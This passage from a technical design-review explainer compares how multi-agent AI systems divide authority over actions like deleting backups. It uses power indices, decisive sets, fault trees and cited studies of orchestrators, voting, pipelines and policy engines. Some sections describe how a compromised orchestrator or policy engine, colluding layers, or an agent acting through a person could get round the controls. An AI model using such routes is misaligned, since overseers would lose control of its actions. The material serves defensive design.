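The results differ because the Banzhaf index counts all swings equally, while the Shapley-Shubik index, as Szajowski and Średnicka explain, gives most weight to swings of very small or very large groups. In the backup design, the checker's swing of the other two agents together counts twice as much under the Shapley-Shubik index as its swing of either one alone. Szajowski and Średnicka show that the absolute Banzhaf index and the Shapley-Shubik index equal two measures of "structural importance" in reliability theory, so a team that has drawn a fault tree can compute both indices from it.

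You cannot tell from a score of 3/5 or 4/6 that the checker has a veto but cannot act alone. Two measures by the sociologist James Coleman, which *A Special Class of TU games* also covers, come closer to showing this. The power to prevent action is a component's swings divided by the number of groups that can bring about the action. With three such groups here, the checker scores 1 and the others 1/3 each. The power to initiate action is a component's swings divided by the number of groups that cannot bring it about, which is five here, counting the empty group. The checker scores 3/5 and the others 1/5 each. Any component with a veto scores 1 for prevention, but only a dictator scores 1 on both measures.

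The indices can also show a side effect of stricter approval. Shapley and Shubik observe that when several bodies must all approve a decision, making one of them easier to block generally increases its share of the power. Suppose the worker needs approval from a panel of three checkers for each deletion. If two of the three must agree, the worker's Shapley-Shubik index is 1/2 and the panel shares the other half. If all three must agree, the worker's index falls to 1/4 and the panel's total rises to 3/4. Each checker can then block any deletion, including those the company needs.

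Some designs do not correspond to any set of weights. Suppose agents 1 and 2 can delete a backup together, and so can agents 3 and 4, but no other pair can. With weights *w*₁ to *w*₄ and quota *q*, this requires

*w*₁ + *w*₂ ≥ *q*, *w*₃ + *w*₄ ≥ *q*, *w*₁ + *w*₃ < *q* and *w*₂ + *w*₄ < *q*.

The first two conditions require a total weight of at least 2*q*, and the last two require a total below 2*q*, so no such weights exist. Starting from the decisive sets is safer, because reviewers can compute both indices from them without any weights.

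### What the indices leave out

If a proposer and a checker must both agree, they form the only decisive set, and each scores 1/2 on both indices. They also score the same on Coleman's measures, each with 1 for prevention and 1/3 for initiation. But only the proposer sets the agenda. If it searches 200 folders and proposes deleting three, the checker cannot get a fourth deleted. Similarly, the checker in the backup design has the highest score although it never picks a folder. So alongside any index, reviewers should note which of the five powers each component holds.

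Neither index accounts for which components tend to agree. The Banzhaf index assumes that each component decides by an independent coin toss, and the Shapley-Shubik index treats every order of agreement as equally likely. In practice, a checker may approve almost everything or share a cause of error with the proposer, but the two would still score 1/2 each. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, warn that correlated failures can create a false appearance of consensus.

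*Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (2026) adapts both indices by weighting each group according to how cohesive or feasible it is. For example, if all other parties in a parliament refuse to work with one party, every winning coalition that includes that party and others gets a weight of zero. The party then has no power, although it remains in the calculation. Reviewers could likewise give extra weight to groups of agents that share a model. But they would have to estimate those weights, and a design on paper gives them little evidence for doing so.

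The scores also depend on how engineers divide the system into components. If someone splits the proposer into a planner and an executor, and both are necessary, the system has three components that must agree and each scores 1/3. The proposer's two parts now have 2/3 between them instead of 1/2, although nothing in the system has changed. The decisive set also looks safer because it has three members instead of two. Moving the system boundary can change the scores too. For example, adding the cloud administrator to the corrected backup design halves the checker's Banzhaf share, from 3/5 to 3/10. Reviewers should compare scores only between designs that have the same boundary and level of detail.

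In most reviews, the list of decisive sets will be more useful than either index, because it requires no assumption about how likely components are to agree and shows directly which ones can act alone. The indices are worth computing for approval panels, weighted votes and comparisons between two versions of the same design.

### Why a message diagram is not a map of authority

Network analysts measure how central a component is in several ways. Its degree is the number of components it exchanges messages with directly. Its betweenness reflects how many of the shortest paths between other components pass through it. Both are easy to compute from a message diagram, but neither shows which components make the decisions.

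| Design | Who exchanges messages | Most central component | Decisive sets for a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| H forwards every message unchanged; the storage service requires A's proposal and B's approval | H ↔ A, H ↔ B, H ↔ C | H | {A, B} |
| H gives A, B and C their tasks and alone holds the storage key | H ↔ A, H ↔ B, H ↔ C | H | {H} |
| A, B and C are peers; only C holds the storage key | A ↔ B, A ↔ C, B ↔ C | None | {C} |
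| A, B and C are peers; the storage service requires approval from any two | A ↔ B, A ↔ C, B ↔ C | None | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} |

In both designs with a hub, H has a degree of 3 and lies on every shortest path between the other components, although it is a dictator in one design and has no authority in the other. The peers all have a degree of 2 and a betweenness of zero, whether one of them can delete backups alone or two must agree.

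Kim and colleagues distinguish communication, which is passing messages, from coordination, which is strategically directing what agents do. Baek and colleagues likewise conclude that topology alone does not determine how secure a multi-agent system is, because systems with similar communication structures can handle identity, authority and shared memory differently.

Centrality can still help reviewers choose which components to examine, because a relay has some authority unless it forwards every message unchanged. If H can drop messages, it can withhold B's approval, and the decisive set becomes {A, B, H}. If it can also forge messages from A and B, it can delete a backup by itself. Digital signatures would prevent the forgery but not the withholding. Reviewers should therefore ask what a highly central component could do to the messages passing through it, especially if it is a language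 model that rewrites them. They should also ask how far a compromise would spread. Baek and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the orchestrator or the routing can influence many agents downstream.

A message diagram can also reveal single points of failure in communication. If H breaks down, A, B and C can no longer reach one another, so an instruction to stop may never arrive. In a fault tree, a single point of failure is a minimal cut set with one member, as IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* explains, and which components qualify depends on the event at the top of the tree. NASA illustrates this with a source of water, two valves in a row and a receiver. The receiver gets no water if the source runs dry or either valve blocks the flow. Water reaches it by accident only if the source and both valves all fail in the opposite way. Similarly, if a deletion requires both A and B,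 an error by one cannot delete a backup, but an outage in either prevents a deletion that the company wants.

### A separate result for each class of action

A fault tree covers only one top event. Analysts drew three trees for the Minuteman missile, one each for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental ignition of the motor and a fault launch, and NASA reports that these gave a complete overview of a complex system. A design review likewise needs a list of decisive sets for each class of action. The lists for the backup system, with the cloud administrator left outside the boundary, might include the following.

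| Class of action | Decisive sets | Can act alone | Can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently delete a backup less than seven years old | {worker, checker}, {maintenance agent, checker} | Nobody | Checker |
| Move a backup to cheaper storage | {worker}, {maintenance agent} | Worker, maintenance agent | Nobody |
| Change the rules on deletion | {engineer 1, engineer 2} | Nobody | Either engineer |

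The rules on deletion need their own row because the people or agents who can change them may play no part in any individual deletion.

A single score for the whole system would hide these differences. Suppose four agents share a system with 20 classes of action. In 19 of them, all four must agree, so each agent's share is 1/4. In the last class, permanent deletion, one agent is a dictator and its share is 1. Averaged over all 20 classes, that agent's share is

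(19 × 0.25 + 1) / 20 ≈ 0.29,

which is close to the 0.25 it would have under a perfectly equal division. If deletions are rare, weighting the average by how often each action occurs would bring the figure even closer to 0.25. Weighting it by potential damage would make the dictator more visible, but reviewers still couldn't tell from the score which action the agent controls.

Even within one class of action, a list is valid only for one state of the system. Vesely and colleagues note that a four-engine aircraft becomes a different system when one engine fails, and one of six possible systems when two fail, depending on which two. If the runtime allows a deletion whenever the checker doesn't answer within a minute, the decisive set {worker, checker} shrinks to {worker} during a checker outage. Some agent systems also change their members, roles or communication paths during a task, which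 Baek and colleagues say makes authorisation and monitoring harder. Reviewers should therefore state which operating conditions each list covers, and make a new list for any outage or role change that alters who must agree.

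## Systems in which one component decides

The checker in the backup system can block every deletion but cannot carry one out. Many systems go further and let one component decide every action of a given type. An agent may hold all the tools itself, an orchestrator may direct workers, or a policy component may decide on proposals from many agents. All three designs centralize decisions, but they distribute the five powers differently.

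| Power | Single agent with every tool | Orchestrator with workers | Central policy decision point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | The agent | Workers, within the tasks that the orchestrator assigns | Any agent |
| Select | The agent | The orchestrator | Each agent, among its own plans |
| Veto | Nobody, unless the runtime checks permissions | The orchestrator, if the runtime waits for its approval | The decision point, and any enforcement layer that must respond first |
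| Execute | The runtime, at the agent's request | Whichever agent has the tool and the credential | The agents' tools, within limits that the enforcement layers apply |
| Change the rules or components | Engineers | Engineers; the orchestrator also writes the workers' instructions | Whoever writes the policy |

### A single agent with every tool

In the simplest central design, one model proposes and selects each action, and the runtime executes it. If there is no permission check, the model alone is a decisive set for every action its tools can perform.

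The main attraction of a single agent is that it works from one history. Kim and colleagues point out that each of its steps can draw on everything that came before. If the agent reads the note "keep for the court case" in its third step, the note is still in its context when it chooses what to delete in its ninth, unless the runtime dropped the note when summarising earlier steps. If one agent reads the note and another chooses what to delete, the first has to send the note in a message.

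Keeping the tools together also saves work. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) gives the example of a software assistant with 18 tools. A single agent with all 18 only has to read their descriptions. If three agents hold six tools each, an agent diagnosing a failure must find out which agents hold the other 12, pass on part of the problem, and interpret the answer without having seen how the other agent reached it.

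When one component decides, one wrong conclusion is enough to cause harm. If the agent wrongly concludes that a project has closed, it can delete the project's files without any other component agreeing. Engineers can reduce the risk only from outside the model, for example with a permission check or a credential that covers fewer folders.

### An orchestrator with workers

An orchestrator controls how the work is divided, but whether it also decides what gets deleted depends on the credentials. The backup system could have the same orchestrator and the same workers in three versions:

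- The orchestrator alone holds the storage key. It is then the only decisive set, and the workers merely advise it.
- A worker holds the key, and the runtime runs its commands without waiting for anyone. The worker can delete a backup alone. So can the orchestrator, if the worker does whatever it is told.
- The runtime requires a proposal from the worker and approval from the orchestrator. The two together form the only decisive set, and each has a veto.

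Developers can easily build the second version by accident, because they often give workers general tools such as a shell. A design with one coordinator can therefore contain several components that can each act alone.

The orchestrator also controls what information the workers receive. According to Banu, workers under a central hub see only their own results unless the hub sends them the others'. A worker told to "delete these 12 folders" cannot flag that one belongs to a court case if only the orchestrator has the list of cases. But the orchestrator also depends on the workers. If it reads only their summaries, the worker that wrote "project closed" in its summary may hold the real authority.

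### A policy decision point with separate enforcement

A policy decision point rules on proposed actions and leaves other components to enforce its rulings. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, applies this idea to agents that work with a company's records. One layer, the "reasoning plane", makes every decision. Despite its name, it is a policy engine that applies written rules and gives the same ruling whenever the inputs are the same. Four other planes enforce its rulings:

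- The network plane controls which services an agent can reach.
- The identity plane issues credentials.
- The endpoint plane checks the machine on which the action will run.
- The data plane limits which records the agent can touch.

Suppose a worker proposes deleting a folder. The reasoning plane considers the worker's plan, what has happened so far in the session, its own earlier rulings and the chain of delegation that led to the request. If *K*₁, *K*₂, …, *Kₘ* are the sets of permissions held along that chain, the worker's effective authority is

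*K** = *K*₁ ∩ *K*₂ ∩ … ∩ *Kₘ*,

that is, only the permissions that every member holds. If an employee may read, move and delete backups but passes only "read" and "move" to the orchestrator, no worker under that orchestrator can delete anything, even if the worker's own account has that right.

The reasoning plane can allow or refuse an action, pause it, refer it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, change the action's arguments, defer it until a condition holds, or order a rollback. It then sends an instruction to each enforcement plane. For example, the identity plane might issue a short-lived credential for one folder while the data plane hides all the others. Each plane reports whether it has carried out its instruction, and the system stores these reports with the original decision in a single record.

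Tallam contrasts this with the usual practice of letting each layer apply its own policy. An agent may have permission to read a confidential document and to email someone outside the company. Separate checks would allow both actions, although together they leak the document. A similar problem could arise with backups. One rule might let an agent delete an original once a copy exists, and another might let it delete temporary copies. An agent that used both rules in turn would destroy the data, unless a component that had recorded the first deletion refused the second.

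Only the reasoning plane formally decides, but other planes can also block an action. The system fails closed, so an action does not go ahead if a plane that must respond first fails to do so. For low-stakes actions, a company's policy may let some planes respond afterwards and roll the action back if there is a problem. A permanent deletion can't be rolled back, so every relevant plane should have to respond first.

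The reasoning plane can also change a proposal's arguments, which gives it more power than a veto. If it can rewrite the path in a delete command, a fault could turn a harmless proposal into a harmful one. Reviewers could require that it only be able to remove folders from a proposed deletion list, not add them.

The evidence for the architecture is limited. Tallam built the policy engine and tested it with simulated agents and enforcement planes. In 5,000 randomly generated delegation chains, it calculated the correct permissions every time and rejected every attempt to pass on a permission that the delegator lacked. A ruling took about 5 to 15 microseconds on average, which is negligible next to a model call. Nobody has yet reported a full-system test with live agents, and Tallam describes such a test as the most important open problem.

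The architecture is also hard to implement in practice. It is supposed to intervene at seven points, from the formation of a plan to the sealing of the record. All current runtimes let outside software intervene when a tool call is about to take effect, but few let it inspect the plan beforehand. Without that access, the reasoning plane has a record of the agent's past actions but no information about what it plans to do next.

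### The case for deciding in one place

A central component can compare information that is split among workers. If one worker lists a folder for deletion and another reports that a court case refers to it, only a component that receives both reports will notice the conflict. Kim and colleagues found some evidence of this benefit when they classified errors in their experiments. The rate of failure to use previously established information was 8.3 per cent for agents under an orchestrator, 11.2 per cent for peers and 24.1 per cent for independent agents. The baseline had a single continuous history, but its rate was still 15.8 to 25.2 per cent.

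A second argument for a central decision point is that investigators have one record to examine. When four layers apply separate policies, one action can produce four decisions in four logs, none of which covers the whole plan. A central decision point can record the request, the rule that applied, the ruling and the result together. This record also needs protection against deletion. Tallam linked each entry cryptographically to the one before it and then deleted entries at random. The links alone revealed 88.2 per cent of the deletions. They missed deletions at the end of the chain, where no later entry pointed to the missing ones. Periodically certifying the latest entry raised the figure to 100 per cent.

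Central records are especially useful when companies connect agents that they did not build. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents delegate work without revealing their plans, tools or prompts. Withholding these details makes it easier for companies to cooperate, but harder to find faults, verify behaviour and assign liability. A central record would show what an outside agent requested and received, though not why it made the request.

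Responsibility can also be clearer. A company can name one owner for the policy and trace a bad deletion to the rule that allowed it. This works only if the owner can change the policy. It works less well when a sound rule was applied to false information, such as a worker's mistaken report, because the policy's owner may have done nothing wrong.

Finally, engineers have less to protect when one component decides. If the centre belongs to every decisive set for an action, they only need to make sure that the centre refuses when it should. In a system where any of three peers can delete a backup alone, they must secure all three.

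### The case against

A centre's position lets it catch other components' mistakes, but also lets its own mistakes spread to them. If an orchestrator takes "old" to mean more than one year old, every worker starts from that assumption. Their reports will then agree, which may look like independent confirmation. The workers also can't easily notice the error, because none of them has seen the employee's original request.

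Information can also get lost on the way to the centre, because agents have to compress what they know into messages. Kim and colleagues call this a "coordination tax". An orchestrator that receives three one-page summaries may have a broader but less detailed view than any single worker.

An attacker who gains control of the central component gets all of its authority. Tallam acknowledges that a compromise of the reasoning plane "would be catastrophic". The proposed safeguard is to rerun recorded decisions through the policy and look for rulings that don't match. This requires a mechanism outside the reasoning plane to protect the record, and it detects a compromise only after the fact. It might also miss an attacker who changes the policy itself, because the harmful rulings would then match the new rules.

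A central decision point can also stop useful work. If it goes down and the system fails closed, no agent can delete anything, including files that the company is legally required to erase. If engineers avoid this by letting actions through during an outage, they create a way to bypass the decision point.

### How the arrangements performed

Kim and colleagues experimentally compared central and other arrangements across 260 configurations, each combining an arrangement, a model and a benchmark. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every arrangement had the same tools and task prompts. The standard teams had three agents, plus an orchestrator where the design called for one.

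The table gives the single agent's success rate on each benchmark, then the relative change under three of the other arrangements. On financial analysis, for example, an increase of 80.8% means success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Orchestrator with workers | Peers | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
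| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information across websites) | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19.2% | −6.5% | +1.7% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

The peers' figure for Terminal-Bench is an average calculated from the results for each model. Hybrids, which combine an orchestrator with some direct contact between workers, scored 73.1 per cent higher than the single agent on financial analysis and 39.1 per cent lower on planning. Their scores were close to the single agent's on office tasks (−1.2 per cent) and software repair (−2.1 per cent).

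The orchestrator performed best only on financial analysis. The average change across all benchmarks and multi-agent arrangements was −0.3 per cent, but individual results included gains and losses of more than 50 per cent.

The logs help explain the two extremes. On a financial question, one worker could study regulation and news, a second the company's official filings and a third the effect on its operations, without needing one another's results. The orchestrator combined their findings at the end. In one Minecraft task, by contrast, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the ingredients and made the item. When an orchestrator handled the task, it gave one worker the recipe, a second the inventory and a third the crafting, although only the crafting needed to be a separate job.

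Banu gives a simple calculation for each situation. In the first, three independent jobs take 8 minutes each and coordination takes 2 minutes, so three workers finish in 10 minutes, compared with 24 for a single agent. In the second, three steps must follow one another and each uses 100 tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Splitting them among three agents requires two hand-overs, each of which uses 25 tokens for the message and 20 for reconstructing the missing context. The total rises from 300 tokens to 390 with no benefit.

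Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents bring little benefit once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but the statistics support it less firmly than that. Under their strictest correction, success is still significantly higher on tasks where a single agent already does well, while the term for the shrinking benefit of extra agents is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.105).

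### How far the comparison can guide a design

The study measured task success, not harmful action, and this is its most important limit for a design review. An agent could answer every financial question correctly and still send an unauthorised payment. The arrangement that does the work best also does not have to be the one that authorises its consequences. A company could use an orchestrator to analyse its backups and still require independent approval before deleting anything.

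Computing effort was also not matched exactly, although Kim and colleagues report equal budgets for all arrangements. Their settings allow a single agent up to 10 steps, while three workers taking three steps in each of five rounds can take 45. In practice, single agents averaged 7.2 turns and orchestrated systems averaged 27.7. Some of the gain on financial analysis may therefore come from doing more work, although the same extra work did not help on planning.

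Their statistical model predicts performance only moderately well. It explains 37.3 per cent of the variation in results held back from fitting (cross-validated R²). A simpler version that includes only the language model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36.0 per cent, so the detailed measures of coordination add little. The full version picked the best arrangement in 87 per cent of held-back cases. However, when Kim and colleagues tried it on three newer language models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid would be best for each of them.

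Several other features of the study limit how far its results generalize. The software and command-line benchmarks used only 20 tasks each, so each result on them has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. Kim and colleagues did not tune the prompts for each model or arrangement. The models date from 2025, and a more capable single agent might change which arrangement performs best.

### What "error amplification" measures

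The study's best-known figures concern error amplification, a term that Kim and colleagues use for two different measures. Task-level amplification compares failure rates:

*A*(task) = failure rate of the multi-agent system / failure rate of the single agent.

Trace-level amplification is an estimate of the extra computation caused by coordination failures, based on the text in the execution logs. Kim and colleagues describe this measure in words but give no formula. The third column below is calculated from the success rates in the second column.

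| Arrangement | Overall success rate | Task-level amplification | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Orchestrator with workers | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Peers | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |

Kim and colleagues give a task-level range of about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly above the values calculated here. On either set of values, the arrangements differ much less in how often they fail than in their trace-level figures. The single agent failed on 53.4 per cent of tasks, so even a system that failed on every task would have a task-level amplification of only 1/0.534, or about 1.9. The trace-level figure of 17 for independent agents therefore cannot mean that they failed 17 times as often as the single agent.

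It is harder to say what the 17.2 represents. Independent agents exchange no messages, and Kim and colleagues found no coordination failures among them when classifying errors. These agents took only 1.6 times as many turns as a single agent, so the figure cannot be a ratio of total work. In the statistical model, trace-level amplification did not predict success on its own once the other measures were included. Kim and colleagues used one amplification value per arrangement for all six benchmarks, so their analysis cannot show whether tasks with more amplification fail more often.

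The independent arrangement was also a weak baseline for the orchestrator because it has no voting or cross-checking. The gap between 17.2 and 4.4 is therefore between no checking and some checking, and it does not show that a central checker is better than a vote. Systems in which peers checked one another through debate had a slightly higher overall success rate than the orchestrated systems.

### A theoretical limit on amplification

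Banu derives an upper limit on amplification that seems at first to contradict the measured 17.2. Suppose *n* workers each complete one part of a task, each makes an error with probability *p*, and the errors are independent. The whole result fails if any error survives. Without checking, the probability of failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ* ≤ *np*.

Dividing by *p*, the failure rate of a single agent in this model, shows that amplification cannot exceed *n*. If a central reviewer catches each error with probability *d*, the probability of failure falls to

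1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))*ⁿ*,

and amplification cannot exceed *n*(1 − *d*). With three workers and an error rate of 10 per cent, the unchecked system fails 27.1 per cent of the time, an amplification of 2.71. A reviewer who catches half the errors reduces this to about 14.3 per cent, or 1.43.

With Kim and colleagues' three workers, the limit would be 3, far below 17.2. The two figures do not conflict, because Banu's limit applies to a ratio of failure probabilities, while 17.2 is an estimate of extra work. The task-level figures are closer to the ratio Banu limits, and they are all well below 3. Banu warns against putting the measured values into the formulas, but still describes 17.2 as a ratio of error rates. Banu cites a version of the study with 180 configurations, whereas the 260-configuration version keeps the two measures separate.

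The limit is also weaker evidence against dividing work than it may seem, because the extra failures come from having more parts that can go wrong, not from giving them to different agents. In Banu's model, the single agent fails with probability *p*, the same as one worker doing one part. If a single agent had to do all *n* parts with the same error rate on each part, it would fail as often as the unchecked workers.

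Nor does the formula include mistakes by the reviewer. Suppose the central reviewer in the example also spoils the final result with probability *h*, independently of the workers. The failure rate becomes

1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *p*(1 − *d*))*ⁿ*.

At *h* = 0.15, this is again about 27.1 per cent, so a reviewer who ruins about one result in seven cancels the whole benefit of catching half the workers' errors. The benefit may also be smaller if the reviewer and the workers run on the same model and so tend to make the same errors.

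### Weak components at the centre

Engineers could test these effects directly with fault injection, which means deliberately making one component fail and measuring how much harm gets through. Kim and colleagues came close to this when they mixed strong and weak models from the same company on BrowseComp-Plus, the web research benchmark.

In these tests, strong workers mattered slightly more than a strong orchestrator. A weak OpenAI orchestrator with strong workers succeeded on 21 per cent of tasks, and a strong orchestrator with weak workers on 19 per cent. The figures were 42 and 37 per cent for Anthropic, and 23 and 18 per cent for Google. Mixed teams under an orchestrator, including one that combined Google and OpenAI models, averaged 12.6 percentage points below teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Mixed teams of peers averaged 2 points above teams made up entirely of the stronger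 model, which suggests that peers may cope better with a weak member.

The Anthropic comparison is uncertain because the paper gives two success rates for the all-strong orchestrated team, 32 per cent and about 43 per cent. More importantly, a weak model is a poor stand-in for a compromised one, because its mistakes are scattered, whereas an attacker can choose the most damaging action and when to take it. To compare designs for the backup system, engineers could plant the same false "project closed" report in an orchestrated version and a peer version, then count how many recent backups each one deletes. They would also need a run in which the orchestrator gives the false instruction, since a test that corrupts only the workers would favour the central design.

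## Systems that divide authority

An orchestrator that issues a false instruction can do as much damage as its own and its workers' credentials allow. Engineers can limit the damage by requiring more than one component for a consequential action. The table compares five designs that do this, using the permanent deletion of a backup as the example.

| Design | Who can cause the deletion | Who can stop it | Main cost |
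|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among three peers, with two approvals needed | Any two peers | Any two peers, by refusing | Every voter must examine every proposal |
| Fixed pipeline | All the stages together, or the last stage alone if nothing checks the earlier stages' work | Any stage before the deletion | Delays add up, and later stages know less about the request |
| Layered controller | Any layer that can reach the storage service | Any layer that engineers have connected so that it can override the others | Engineers find it hard to predict how the layers will interact |
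| Separation of duties | The proposer and the approver together | Either of them | The approver's time |
| Planning model with services that decide | The model, within the rules; the model and a human approver, outside them | The service, or the human approver in cases that need one | Engineers must write rules for every consequential operation |

### Voting among peers

In a vote, several agents examine the same proposal, and the runtime carries it out if enough of them approve. If *k* of *n* voters must approve, every group of *k* voters is a decisive set, and *n* − *k* + 1 refusals block the action.

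Choosing a threshold means trading off two kinds of mistake. Suppose each of three voters wrongly approves 10 per cent of harmful deletions and wrongly refuses 10 per cent of useful ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Approvals needed | Harmful deletions that go ahead | Useful deletions that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three of three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

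Voters that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so requiring extra approvals usually protects less than these figures suggest.

Peers can also agree on something that the company forbids. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a design for company IT systems partly run by agents, therefore treats an agreement among agents as only a proposal, which a separate component must authorise. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a framework for enforcing rules on agents while they run, says that peers have no central place to check the rules of the whole workflow. It proposes a "virtual orchestrator", a component that holds the rules and that agents must consult before any action involving another agent. A system of peers may therefore contain one component on which all the others depend, and reviewers should include it in the fault tree.

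### Fixed pipelines

In a pipeline, agents work in a fixed order, each using the previous agent's output. For example, one agent might list old folders, a second might take those that belong to open projects off the list, and a third might delete the folders that remain on it. Ordinary code sets the order, so no agent can skip the check for open projects or choose a more lenient checker.

Each agent can stop the work by passing nothing on. The third agent can delete any backup folder by itself if its key works for all of them, whatever the other two have listed. If the storage service accepts only folder paths that both earlier agents have signed, a deletion needs all three.

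Each stage of a pipeline adds delay and can lose information. Besanson notes that agents in the middle may not see everything the user intended. If an employee says "leave the Leeds project alone" and the first agent omits this from its output, no later agent can follow the instruction.

A pipeline also enforces only the checks that engineers thought to include. Besanson simulated 1,000 purchase orders under several kinds of control. A fixed workflow rule stopped every order above €50,000 that lacked approval. But the workflow had no rule for first-time suppliers, so about 129 orders went to them without the required review. Besanson built this gap into the simulation, so the result illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

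### Layered robot controllers

In 1986 the roboticist Rodney Brooks described a controller for a mobile robot that had no central planner. He built it in layers, each adding a behaviour to those below it. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third made it explore. All the layers ran at the same time. A higher layer could replace a signal going into part of a lower layer, or block a signal coming out, for a set period. If a higher layer failed, the lower ones kept running, so a robot that stopped exploring could still avoid obstacles.

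The connections between layers determine which layer can override the others. The collision layer keeps its veto only if no other layer can block its stop signal. Similarly, a small program below a software planning agent could block the deletion of the last copy of any file, but it has a veto only if the planning agent cannot override the block.

This design suits fast reactions because no layer has to wait for a central decision. However, no component contains the whole plan, so engineers have to work out the system's behaviour from the interactions between layers, which becomes harder with every layer they add.

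### Separation of duties

Separation of duties assigns the steps of a sensitive operation to different people or programs, so that none of them can complete it alone. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described a closely related principle, "separation of privilege", in their 1975 paper on protecting information in computers. They argued that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because separate people or programs can hold the keys, and one mistake or one dishonest keyholder is then not enough to open it.

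The cost of requiring a separate approver is that person's time, plus the delay whenever the approver is busy or away.

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) applies the principle to the documents that agents consult, such as company policies. In its "governed" mode, each new version of a document starts as a draft, which agents cannot use until a reviewer other than the draft's author approves it. The software checks this in the interface that changes a document's status, so nobody can avoid the rule by modifying their editing program.

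The rule is off by default. In the "ungoverned" mode, which Sulpovar and colleagues recommend for prototypes and personal collections, the system approves new documents automatically. A one-line configuration change switches the rule on, so reviewers should find out who could switch it off. They should also check who controls each account. ContextNest typically identifies people by email address, and an agent with access to two accounts could write a policy from one and approve it from the other.

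### A planning model with services that decide

Engineers can also let a language model plan the work while conventional software keeps authority over consequential operations. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (Yu, Rabhi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design, which divides an enterprise system into ten responsibilities. A model only chooses the next step and performs the inference behind that choice. Conventional services control access, retrieve information, and authorise and execute every action.

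In one example built for investment managers, the model can ask a service to submit a trade, but the service first checks the trade against the fund's limits. The service stores these limits itself, and a request cannot change them. If the trade complies, the service clears it, so the manager's request and the model's choice to submit are enough. If the trade breaks a limit and the manager asks for an exception, the service holds the trade until a second person with the right to grant exceptions approves it.

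The model could still get a bad trade cleared if it supplied false figures for the check. To prevent this, the runtime passes the holdings and the calculated figures from one service to the next without letting the model write them.

The worked example in the paper answers a question about the carbon intensity of a portfolio of four semiconductor companies. It takes 27 exchanges, counting requests and replies separately. Three carry the question in and the answer out, four retrieve definitions, and ten carry calculations. The other ten are presumably calls to the model and its replies. Answering this question only requires reading data, so it never involves the trading controls. Questions that involved a trade took 31 to 33 exchanges, and the range across all seven questions was 5 to 41. Each request took less than a minute. Yu and colleagues did not test an undivided version, so these counts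 don't show how many exchanges dividing authority adds.

The boundaries held in every test, but the evidence comes from one small system, tested by its own designers, who ran each of the seven questions three times. They did not connect it to a real trading system, so it recorded cleared trades without executing them. Yu and colleagues also warn that their separation is logical and becomes a security boundary only if the components have separate credentials, privileges and failure domains.

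A service of this kind enforces only the rules written for it. It can check exactly whether a trade is within a limit, but it can't assess whether a trade within that limit is foolish.

### Three separate powers in the AAM/5C model

Goujon divides authority further by separating the decision to allow an action from the power to issue permission for it. The design is called AAM/5C, short for Autonomic Architecture Model / 5 Capabilities. It has seven layers, three of which hold the separate powers:

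- Layer 4 proposes. Its language models diagnose problems and plan actions.
- Layer 6 decides. A policy engine compares the proposal with signed rules and signs a record of its verdict.
- Layer 5 issues a token, a digital permit for one action that expires after a set time and is tied to the verdict.

A small conventional program called a policy enforcement point then checks the token before the action takes effect. In one of Goujon's examples, layer 4 proposes rerouting network traffic to increase sales. Layer 6 rejects the proposal because the policy forbids routing changes while engineers are deploying software, so layer 4 must find another solution.

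An action normally needs all three layers, and each can block it. Layer 5 can withhold a token even after a favourable verdict. The separation has value only if the three powers do not collude to get around the rules. Goujon gives three arguments that this condition can hold.

First, layer 4 cannot rewrite the rules. A human policy engineer drafts them, two other people must sign them, and agents have no write access to the system's rule storage. Second, layer 5 cannot grant permission on its own, because it issues tokens only for actions that layer 6 has approved. Third, layer 6 always gives the same verdict for the same information, so an agent cannot gain an exception through persuasion.

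As Goujon acknowledges, the third argument is incomplete, because an agent that supplies false information will reliably get a false verdict. The design therefore requires layer 6 to collect the decisive facts itself or get them from components other than the agent under evaluation. One of those components is layer 5, which reports how agents have behaved and whether any are in quarantine. An attacker who controlled layer 5 could report that a quarantined agent was in good standing, wait for layer 6 to approve the agent's proposal, and issue the token. For actions that depend on those reports, layers 4 and 5 could therefore bring about a forbidden action together while layer 6 worked as designed. Layer 6 is also a weak point, because a compromised policy engine could approve forbidden actions and layer 5, working normally, would issue tokens for them.

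Goujon describes the case against collusion as reasoned but not formally proven. The design guarantees only that every action passing through an enforcement point carries a valid authorisation, provided the enforcement points work correctly and the keys are secure. Tests have yet to show whether agents can avoid the enforcement points. The proposed test would miss an agent that got a person or an ordinary script to act for it.

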